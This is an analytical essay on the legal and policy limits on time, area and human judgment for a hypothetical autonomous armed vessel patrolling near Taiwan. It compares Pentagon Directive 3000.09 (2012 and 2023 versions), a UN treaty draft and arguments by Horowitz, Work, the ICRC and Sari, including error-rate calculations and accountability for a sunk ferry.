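East of Taiwan, the geography no longer helps the commander keep the authorized area small. China's coast guard began patrolling there in 2026, with an average of two ships a month since June, and Bloomberg's *China Mounts Fresh Campaign to Encircle Taiwan With Patrols* (2026) calculates that the patrols covered 27,100 square nautical miles. If two Chinese warships were equally likely to be anywhere in that area during a blockade, a square 20 nautical miles on each side would contain an average of 0.03 warships at any moment. The commander would have to authorize a much larger area or a much longer patrol, and either would bring more civilian ships within the weapon's reach.

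Taiwan would need many of the ships in those waters. Bloomberg calls the Pacific coast a vital lifeline to American allies, and in Aquatic Tiger the American team focused on keeping supply routes open there. American and Japanese warships were operating nearby. Confining the search to the Luzon Strait and the approaches to ports would narrow it, but supply ships would also gather in the approaches to Taiwan's eastern ports.

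Underwater vehicles have a better chance of surviving in the deeper, wider water than in the Taiwan Strait, and would usually be harder for China to find. A commander could therefore keep them there longer, perhaps for weeks, but would know much less about which ships they would meet.

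## What do current US policy and the United Nations text require?

An American commander could send the armed vessel to the Luzon Strait only if the Pentagon had approved that kind of weapon. The latest public version of its policy on such approvals, Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), requires autonomous weapons to keep to limits on time and area. States have negotiated a text at the United Nations that lists more kinds of limit, but it is not yet binding. Neither document sets a maximum size for the area or a maximum length for the patrol.

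### Time and area in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

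Losing the communications link does not trigger this rule. The vessel in the example loses contact at hour 30 but may still attack if it can finish inside the square by hour 112. If it finds a landing ship with five minutes left and its torpedo needs seven minutes to reach it, the vessel would have to abandon the attack because it cannot contact an operator.

The glossary does not define "engagement", so there is some doubt about how much the vessel has to stop. If the word means a single attack, a vessel that cannot finish one attack within its limits abandons that attack and may start another. If it means the whole patrol, the vessel has to stop altogether. The second reading is safer when the vessel has lost its position, because it will have the same problem with the next ship.

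The limits also depend on what the commander intends. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, reads the rule as preventing the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He led the working group that drafted the original directive, and the wording supports his reading. But an order to attack landing ships anywhere in the Philippine Sea for 70 days has a boundary and an end date, and a vessel that followed it would be acting as its commander intended. A reckless order could therefore satisfy the rule, because compliance depends on whether the weapon keeps to the order.

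Other parts of the directive would have to rule out such an order. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Before development starts, senior officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which would include the ferries and fishing boats in the area.

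### What changed in 2023

The table compares the main provisions with those in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original version.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as required | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
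| Risks to non-targets | Not on the reviewers' list | Reviewers must check them before development |
| Lost communications | A separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft | No separate rule |
| Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vessels | Senior approval required | Senior approval not required |
| Urgent waivers | Cannot remove the legal review | The waiver clause makes no exception for the legal review |
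| Mines | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The area limit is the most important addition for a vessel that travels for days. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon that attacked within the allowed time but 50 miles outside its assigned area would have met the rule on engagements, although it might have broken others. Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no trial can guarantee how software will behave against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

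The directive still does not cover mines, so its time and area rule would not apply to CAPTOR, even though CAPTOR chose its own targets. A drone boat with the same torpedo and acoustic library would have to meet the rule. The directive's glossary does not define "mine". Drone boats would not become mines just because Clark and Patt call a group of drones a "mobile minefield", but a craft that settles on the seabed and waits for weeks is harder to classify.

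The directive also covers only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in using armed drones.

### Approval and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

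The exemptions mainly cover defence. For example, a navy ship can use a supervised autonomous weapon against incoming missiles without this review. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, provided the weapons attack objects and operators can stop them. A vessel designed to hunt landing ships for three days without contact with its operators does not fit these exemptions well, because it is attacking and nobody can intervene.

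US policy does not prohibit the United States from developing or using such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), though press reports have sometimes described it as a ban. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Just Security argues that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it knows of no reports to the contrary. The two accounts are compatible because the Pentagon is allowed to approve such a weapon, but there is no public sign that it has. Candidates may be coming, however. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

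Officials approve a weapon for a particular use. A later version needs a new review if its software, targets or operating environment differ so much that it falls outside that approval. A vessel approved to attack landing ships in the Taiwan Strait would probably need one before the Navy adapted it to attack frigates enforcing a blockade in the Philippine Sea. Before the weapon enters service, officials must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is useful between patrols, but a vessel cannot receive the correction while it is out of contact.

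The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, such as a war over Taiwan. The waiver clause covers the approval process but not the general policy paragraph, which also contains the time and area rule. On that wording, a weapon fielded under a waiver must still keep to its limits, but senior officials no longer have to verify that it can. The armed services also have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews, which partly makes up for the loss of the 2012 exception for those reviews.

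The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, records a later provision from Congress on notification of waivers under the directive. Notification gives outsiders a chance to object but does not by itself stop a waiver.

### The lost-link rule

The 2012 directive had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed craft. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon could engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an authorized human operator had already selected. A drone boat steered by video could therefore continue towards the ship its operator had chosen, but could not select another.

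The 2023 version drops this sentence but keeps parts of the rule in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and in the approval rules. Any weapon with an autonomous mode needs the senior review unless one of the exemptions applies, even if crews normally operate it by remote control. A boat has such a mode if it switches from video steering to its own search when an enemy jams it.

The practical change may be small, because in 2012 a weapon that did not fit the semi-autonomous category could also go to senior officials for approval. But engineers no longer have a plain instruction about what the weapon must not do when the link fails, and have to work it out from the definitions and the approval rules. The 2012 instruction applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have restrained the vessel in the example.

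### A class or a group?

The vessel's order to attack "amphibious landing ships" names a class of target. Under the 2023 directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. Neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as one model of tank, counts as a specific target group. Narrowing the order from "landing ships" to one named design would therefore not make the vessel semi-autonomous.

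Suppose instead that a patrol aircraft finds three landing ships sailing together, and the commander selects those three. The vessel may then decide which to attack first and still count as semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen the group. But the group is hard to track. Two ships that sail in opposite directions at 15 knots are 30 nautical miles apart after an hour, which is more than the width of the square. If the vessel arrives 40 hours later and finds the three ships mixed with three others of the same design, half the ships that fit its profile are ones the commander did not select, though they may be lawful targets.

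A Just Security article describes the same problem on land. Aircraft detect a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, even within the area where the commander sent the swarm. According to the article, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the group. The article asks the Pentagon to define how tightly bound a group must be.

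The directive's treatment of homing missiles makes the boundary less clear. A missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its users rely on procedures "to maximize the probability" that its seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The directive sets no minimum probability. In the 1980s Tomahawk simulation, most of the missiles that hit a ship hit the wrong one. The missile might still have counted as semi-autonomous under the present definition if the crew launching it had selected a ship and done what they could to keep others out of the seeker's view.

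Tight limits on area and time can therefore make targeting a class of ships almost the same as targeting a specific group. If a missile reaches a small area ten minutes after reconnaissance, and the only ships there are the three that the commander selected, a profile for "landing ships" will match only those three. During a 72-hour patrol, new ships can keep arriving, so the profile can soon match landing ships that the commander did not select.

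### An updated directive, due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the defense secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention the time and area limits, so it does not require the update to keep or remove them.

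One week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. These changes could weaken the limits in practice even if their wording stayed the same. For example, a rule that a vessel must stay inside its square is much less effective if nobody has tested the vessel's navigation against jamming.

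By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published an updated directive. It may have issued one without releasing it, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the current policy may be secret. The 2023 text is the best public guide to the rules, but its time and area limits may have been changed or removed.

There are reasons to expect the Pentagon to loosen its rules. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon also wants to field more drones quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a planned headquarters to lead this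 work is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The milestones in her report do not include a new directive.

Other parts of the memorandum support stricter limits. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system as it operates and correct it when necessary. Taken literally, this requirement would be hard to meet with a vessel that nobody can reach for 82 hours. The Pentagon could answer that the vessel is controllable by design and has only temporarily lost its link, or that its programmed limits provide the correction. A revised directive would need to specify which interpretation applies.

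The 2012 version of the directive already required the Pentagon to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, so CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* slightly overstates the change when it describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. But a yearly review is much more frequent and could change the rules several times during the life of one class of vessel.

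### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates an action, with systems in which AI initiates it while a human monitors. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

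Human monitoring needs a communications link, so a vessel that fights out of contact counts as completely autonomous. According to Bloomberg, the chapter anticipates such systems, and nothing Bloomberg quotes would exempt them from the approvals in Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also recognizes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not introduce any guidelines.

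A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that fully describes current practice, the United States is not using anything like the vessel in the example. However, a directive or an approval decision would be better evidence than a statement to a journalist of what the department will allow later.

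### The text negotiated at the United Nations

The table compares the American directive with the December 2025 draft from the expert group that negotiates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

| Limit | US directive, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A timeframe consistent with the commander's intentions | Duration |
| Area | A geographic area consistent with the commander's intentions | Geographical scope and a defined perimeter |
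| Targets | No listed limit, but a class makes the weapon autonomous | Types of targets |
| Number of attacks | Not named, though "other constraints" could include it | Number of engagements |
| Making the weapon safe | Stop the engagement or ask an operator | Deactivation or self-neutralization |

The UN draft is closer than US policy to the example order, which has a cap on attacks and a fallback action as well as the three main limits. The last row matters most after hour 112, because the US time limit ends the vessel's attack without making its warhead safe. The Pentagon's separate safety standards might require more.

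The July 2026 draft no longer contained the "by nature" restriction, and Human Rights Watch reported that states weakened the text before adopting the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in September. The December draft therefore shows which limits states were discussing but is not a reliable guide to the wording they accepted.

The group's chair also recorded an understanding that a system is still autonomous if people specify only a target class and the system picks its own targets within it. Under that understanding, the case is different if personnel choose a specific group. This closely matches the American distinction, and it prevents a state from easily evading any future rules by claiming that a person selected every landing ship by typing "landing ships" into the order. It leaves open the question raised in Just Security about the scattered tanks. A chair's understanding also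 carries less weight than text that states have adopted.

In November 2026, the convention's Review Conference gave states two years to develop an instrument, which could become either a treaty or a set of political commitments. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and negotiators could still remove any of the limits in the table. For now, a navy planning the 72-hour patrol has to follow IHL and its own national policy, and the UN text adds no legal duty.

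### Numbers, tests and rules for the sea

Neither document gives a maximum area, a maximum duration or an acceptable error rate. Under the American directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not set those thresholds.

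There is reason to leave out universal figures, because twenty square miles may be too large an area in a harbour approach and needlessly small around a convoy far out at sea. But a policy could still require the commander to state a figure and show how it was calculated. For the patrol in the exposure model, the commander would report the 2.6 errors expected over 72 hours, along with the traffic count and error rate used to calculate them.

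The directive requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, but it does not specify a pass mark or the number of trials. A navy that wants 95% confidence that its software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian ships for landing ships would need about 300 independent tests without a mistake, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Three hundred passages by the same ferry would not count, because they are not independent. To show with the same confidence that the error rate per image is below 0.015%, the navy would need about 20,000 independent images without a mistake.

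Both texts are also general rules for weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Neither specifies how large a position error an autonomous vessel may have before it must stop attacking, or what it should do if its engine fails and it drifts. Neither explains how to protect a submarine that falls behind schedule, or a ship that receives safe conduct after the autonomous vessel has lost contact. The San Remo Manual covers protected ships, but it is not binding.

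A navy would have to settle these points in its own rules of engagement and weapon safety rules, which Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to follow. Navies often keep their rules of engagement secret in wartime, so a ferry owner might be unable to find out how much error the navy had decided to accept.

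## Does authorization given hours or days earlier count as human control?

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify how long before an attack they may do so. In the example, the commander can make no decisions after contact fails at hour 30, but the vessel may sink a ship as late as hour 112. Supporters of autonomous weapons think the earlier decision is enough if the commander was well informed. Critics reply that nobody can judge whether attacking a ship is lawful before it has been found.

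### Judgment before launch

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, makes the supporters' case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests continuous supervision, which many existing weapons also lack. He wants a person to make an informed decision before anyone uses force. His example is a future missile in an air battle where jamming has cut communications. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz says the same human decision lies behind the radar-guided missiles that air forces already fire, and that the only difference is a more capable seeker.

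Horowitz extends this argument to uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone to shoot down enemy bombers. This case is much closer to the armed vessel because the aircraft would look for targets throughout a mission. He calls it a harder case but again concludes that the commander who authorized the mission exercised the judgment and is accountable for the result.

In May 1943, American aircraft began dropping Fido, a torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered itself towards them. US forces have let weapons finish attacks on their own ever since, especially beyond the operator's line of sight, according to a CNAS paper. Unguided weapons gave people even less control. Half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the target, and no crew could call one back. In the same paper, Robert Work argues that a general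 rule requiring live supervision would hold autonomous weapons to a standard that nobody applies to unguided ones, and could push commanders towards less precise weapons.

Supervision also fails. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work attributes this to commanders having too much to process at once, and thinks better automation might have prevented it. He also cites an analysis that traced about half the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by people. If software recognizes landing ships better than a tired officer does, requiring the officer to identify them could lead to more deaths.

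Supporters can therefore say that the commander of the armed vessel makes every decision a commander normally makes, choosing the place, the period and the class of target with knowledge of the tested error rate and the likely traffic. The commander does not know which ship the vessel will hit, but an artillery commander does not know which soldier a shell will kill either. Under Work's proposed principles, a weapon's choice of target meets the standard of human judgment if it completes an engagement "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to attack lawfully.

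The weak point is the word "directly". Aircrews typically dropped Fido where a submarine had just dived, so the torpedo had only minutes to find a target that a person had already located. Most of the eight decades of experience is with weapons like this. There is much less experience with weapons that search for long periods, since the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS and the Navy never fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in combat. Work's principles also require anyone who authorizes an attack to have enough information about the target and its surroundings, including whether noncombatants are present. A commander who has that information at hour 30 may no longer have it at hour 90.

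### Facts that arise after launch

In a position paper of December 2025, the ICRC argues that because commanders do not know the specific target when they activate an autonomous weapon, they must judge beforehand whether every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, would be lawful. This judgment must allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks commanders can make it only under strict constraints, and wants states to confine such weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

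Whether an attack is proportionate can change greatly over a few days. Suppose on the first day a landing ship full of troops is sailing alone towards the beach. Sinking it would bring a large military advantage and endanger no civilians. By the third day, the landing has failed, and the same ship lies empty beside a crowded ferry. The advantage is now much smaller and the likely civilian harm much greater, but the ship may still fit the target profile. A single decision made at hour 30 cannot be right in both situations unless the software can distinguish them.

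The duty to cancel an attack extends only to what is feasible. Suppose headquarters learns at hour 60 that a ferry carrying evacuees is about to cross the square, but cannot contact the autonomous vessel. Read literally, the rule may excuse everyone, because cancelling is not feasible.

In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot use the nature of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon, which closes most of that loophole. If a crewed ship, or the same vessel with a relay aircraft overhead, could have done the job, the law may have required the commander to choose that option. The duty to cancel therefore matters most before launch, while the commander can still choose. The reason the link is down also matters. A commander who orders radio silence has given up a feasible precaution and needs a good military reason, while one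 whose link the enemy has jammed may have had no alternative.

The ICRC does not demand a working communications link in every case. Where supervision is not feasible, it wants an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism with a backup. But it also holds that neither such a mechanism nor advance instructions are a sufficient precaution by themselves. Its position therefore seems to allow earlier authorization to count as human control over a weapon out of contact, but only rarely.

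It is less clear how strictly these duties apply at sea. Their detailed wording comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. The treaty's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" without listing them. The San Remo Manual includes a duty to cancel attacks, but the manual is not binding. A naval lawyer could accept that customary law requires precautions at sea and still argue for a looser version than the ICRC's.

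### What counts as one attack?

The same treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A torpedo hit is plainly an attack, but the definition does not establish when the attack began, which affects whether a human was in control at that point. The table shows the main possibilities for the 72-hour patrol.

| What counts as one attack | When it starts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
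| The whole patrol | When a person activates the vessel | One human assessment covers everything, and the duty to cancel lasts throughout |
| Each search | When the vessel starts a new search | Each search needs a fresh assessment, and so needs contact with the vessel |
| Each strike, counted from activation | When a person activates the vessel | The commander must judge every possible strike in advance |
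| Each strike, counted from selection | When the vessel selects a ship | Nobody is in contact when the attack begins |

The ICRC treats an attack as starting at activation, which it defines as the point where the weapon no longer needs a person to select and engage targets. For the armed vessel, this is arguably when it leaves port with its orders, even though the software prevents it from engaging targets until hour 40. On that reading, an attack could last up to 112 hours. The commander could still cancel it during the first 30 hours, and would have good reason to review the order just before contact was likely to fail.

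This reading includes something each side wants. A human is in charge when the attack starts, as supporters of advance authorization want. But each strike also has to be lawful separately, so the commander cannot weigh one sunk ferry against all the landing ships that the vessel might sink in three days.

That kind of offsetting would be easier to defend if the whole patrol were one attack. Several states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess military advantage from an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only for a finite event whose strikes belong together, such as strikes on the separate radars of one air-defence system. Two strikes on the same flotilla within an hour might qualify, but unrelated strikes on the first and third days would not, even if the same vessel fired both torpedoes.

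Treating each search as an attack fits the short attack periods described earlier, but only if a signed message starts each period, because a vessel that starts one on a timer begins a new attack based on an old assessment.

Most people would say that a vessel attacks a ship when it chooses the ship and fires, so dating the attack from target selection comes closest to ordinary speech. But if a person must also assess each attack when it starts, no autonomous weapon can be lawful under this definition.

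### Who has to verify the target?

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, challenges the assumption that a person must make every part of the assessment. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines the duty to verify targets and divides it into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
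3. Decide whether the target is a military objective in law.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps concerned, which he calls individuation.

The commander of the armed vessel can do the third task before launch by deciding that enemy landing ships are military objectives. The vessel does the fourth task and part of the first two when it compares a contact with its target profile. Approving the class does not verify that any particular contact belongs to it, because the contact may be a ferry.

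Sari finds support for this in the drafting of the treaty and in military manuals. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, for example, require attackers to keep reassessing a target until they attack, even when it is on an approved list. He also cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The appeal judges did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and looked at who the targets were in specific incidents. By the same reasoning, a ship's presence in the authorized square would not show that anyone had verified it was a lawful target.

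So nobody can finish verifying the target when the vessel is activated. Sari argues that the proportionality assessment has to wait too, because it depends on the actual target and its surroundings. Up to this point, his analysis supports the critics.

The treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Sari thinks nothing in it prevents them from using a machine for the tasks. He argues that if people had to make every legal assessment themselves, and could not identify the ship in advance, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, so Sari thinks it should stop claiming that machines may never make such assessments. He would ask whether the machine performs the tasks well enough. If people could feasibly perform them with more confidence, the attacker must involve people, other things being equal. But if waiting for them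 would destroy the military advantage, the attacker may be able to leave all four tasks to a capable machine.

This helps supporters argue that an attack can be lawful, since a vessel far from any human could still comply with the law. But it weakens their claim that a human controls the attack. Horowitz and Work place the decisive judgment before launch, but according to Sari, a necessary part of that judgment remains to be made after launch. When the vessel makes it, the commander has controlled the conditions of the attack but not the choice of ship.

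A commander can verify in advance everything a weapon could hit only if no unknown ship can enter the area before the weapon strikes. A missile meets this condition if it reaches a small area before any other ship can join those the commander has already identified there, though Sari could answer that such a missile is not autonomous.

Sari sees three ways to handle proportionality after launch: the weapon can send its data to a person, weigh the harm itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Without a link, the armed vessel cannot send its data, and he reports near-universal agreement that present AI is not good enough to weigh the harm. Breaking off is easier at sea than in a city, because ships are usually further apart than buildings. If the vessel held its fire whenever another ship was within 2 nautical miles of the target, the rule would block only about 12% of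 attacks at the density in the exposure model, one civilian ship per 100 square nautical miles. But the vessel could not detect civilians aboard the target itself, and an enemy could protect a landing ship by keeping a ferry beside it.

The target profile also affects how much the machine has to judge. Sari compares Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose software learns what types of target look like. Harpy recognizes a hostile radar by its emissions, which define the class. The SPICE-250 relies on appearance, which is only a proxy for what makes the object a lawful target. The armed vessel also relies on a proxy, because a ramp and a certain length do not make a ship military. The commander's approval of the class therefore settles less about whether a particular ship is a lawful target than it would for a radar.

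### How far does the mine analogy go?

The law already allows one weapon, the mine, whose users make their last decision long before it strikes. Under the 1996 protocol on landmines, as the ICRC points out, several rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine. The ICRC classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees because a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between targets. For the question of control, this disagreement matters less than the fact that, with both mines and autonomous weapons, a person picks the place, a sensor triggers the force, and nobody knows the victim in advance.

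A government that defends the 72-hour patrol by comparing it to mines should be willing to meet the conditions placed on mines, by announcing the danger area and fitting a reliable self-neutralization mechanism. Hague Convention VIII requires some contact mines to become harmless once nobody controls them, and the 1996 protocol adds fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. States have accepted advance authorization for some mines under such conditions, but most decided that no precautions made it acceptable for anti-personnel mines, which they banned outright in 1997.

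By a rough calculation, the armed vessel would endanger about as many civilian ships as one indiscriminate mine. Its target profile excludes 99% of them, but its sensors reach much further than the mine's. Assume an influence mine that any ship sets off by passing within 50 metres. At the traffic density and speed in the exposure model, about 0.18 civilian ships a day would come that close. The armed vessel, which classifies ships within 3 nautical miles, would examine about 20 civilian ships a day and wrongly identify 1% of them, or about 0.2 a day, as targets.

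The vessel's mobility weakens the analogy. A crew that knows the position of an anchored mine can steer around it, but a chart is little help against a vessel that moves and can fire at a ship several miles away. The mine also stays in place if its electronics fail, while the vessel may drift out of its square. But unlike a simple contact mine, the vessel can count its attacks, stop on schedule and return home.

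The treaty on cluster munitions offers a closer precedent for weapons that search. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. States were therefore willing to accept weapons that find their own targets under these conditions. But such submunitions search for only seconds, so the exemption is weak support for authorizing a patrol that lasts several days.

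### A missile, a loitering munition and a patrol

The table compares the two positions on three invented missions, each in the 20-mile square with the traffic assumed in the exposure model. The commander has a complete picture of the square at launch and no contact with the weapon afterwards. Neither side has commented on these missions, so the last two columns are inferred from the arguments above.

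| Mission | Civilian ships that enter after launch | Supporters | The ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, 20 minutes | About 1 | Human control, as with existing missiles | Acceptable if the missile can reach only military objectives |
| Loitering munition, 6 hours | About 21 | Human control if the target profile is reliable | Acceptable only if civilians will stay away |
| Armed vessel, 5 days | About 430 | Human control only if the commander's information will last | Very hard to justify |

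For the missile, the commander can satisfy both sides by restricting attacks to a 10-mile square at the centre of the 20-mile square. A 15-knot ship travels 5 nautical miles in the 20 minutes before the missile arrives. If the whole 20-mile square is free of civilian ships at launch, no civilian ship travelling at that speed can reach the inner square in time to be there when the missile arrives.

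The same method fails for the loitering munition. To protect the inner square for six hours, the commander would need an empty margin of 90 nautical miles on every side. The full square would cover about 36,000 square nautical miles and contain some 360 civilian ships in ordinary traffic. For the five-day patrol, the margin would be 1,800 nautical miles.

At six hours, supporters and critics therefore clearly disagree. The commander can no longer know which ships will be present and must rely on the weapon to recognize them. Supporters accept this if the weapon has done well in tests, and their case is good when the target profile requires a military radar signal that no ferry sends. Their case is weaker when the profile is based on a ship's outline. With an error rate of 1%, the munition would have about a one-in-five chance of misidentifying at least one civilian ship. However good the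 profile, the ICRC would want evidence that civilian ships were absent for the whole six hours.

On the five-day patrol, the expected number of errors rises to more than four. Among supporters, Horowitz requires an informed decision, and Work requires information about noncombatants in the area. With ordinary traffic, a commander would have to ignore both conditions to approve the patrol. Supporters and the ICRC still disagree about waters that most civilian ships have left. If 90% stayed away, about 43 ships would still enter. A supporter could accept that risk for an important enough target, while the ICRC wants no civilians present.

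The length of the patrol also makes it harder to argue that supervision was not feasible. An enemy may be able to jam a missile's link for 20 minutes, but would find it harder to keep a vessel completely out of contact for five days. If the vessel could safely listen for orders twice a day, the duty to do everything feasible would probably require that.

Advance authorization gives a commander real control over the place, the period and the kind of target. The commander also controls which ship the weapon attacks, but only while they can still know what ships might be there. In the 20-mile square with ordinary traffic, that knowledge lasts about an hour, since the average civilian ship crosses the square in 67 minutes. In water that is actually closed to civilians, it could last for days.

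### Who answers for a sunk ferry?

Suppose the vessel stays within every limit and sinks a passenger ferry 90 hours into its patrol. Horowitz would hold the commander who authorized the patrol accountable. Work agrees that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and adds that people must take responsibility for any uncertainty about an attack's outcome. He wants every unintended attack on noncombatants investigated.

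A commander can be accountable for a decision without being guilty of a crime. Sari describes verification as a duty of conduct, which means that the attacker must do everything feasible but need not get the right result. A commander who met that duty may have broken no rule, even if the attack hit the wrong target. Criminal liability is usually narrower still, because the statute of the International Criminal Court covers attacks that someone intentionally directs against civilians.

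That gap existed before autonomous weapons. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed by the *Vincennes*, without admitting legal liability. People in the ship's control room had decided to fire.

An estimate of the risk could make the commander's legal position worse. Under the assumptions of the exposure model, the 72-hour patrol had a 93% chance of at least one false identification. A commander who had seen that figure could not call the sinking an unforeseeable mistake. In an equivalent case on land, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On this view, the commander broke the law by authorizing the patrol, even though the vessel kept to its limits. Avoiding the estimate would not help, because the ICRC also considers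 it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what could trigger it. The case would be much less clear if the estimated chance had been 1%, and no rule sets a threshold.

Others may share the blame, such as staff who used an old traffic count or testers who left the local ferry out of their trials. The 2021 study by Boulanin and colleagues treats as unresolved whether one person or several are responsible for using an autonomous weapon, and how their contributions combine. The state is easier to hold responsible because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole. The ferry's owners would still have to show that the state had broken a rule, but not which officer was at fault.

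Boulanin and colleagues say a weapon can be used lawfully only if investigators can trace its operation and effects back to the people responsible. An armed vessel that sinks itself 112 hours into its mission takes its sensor records with it. The navy could have it release a floating recorder or transmit its log first, but either could reveal the mission to the enemy. Without such a record, the commander who is supposed to answer for the attack might not even know that the vessel had fired.
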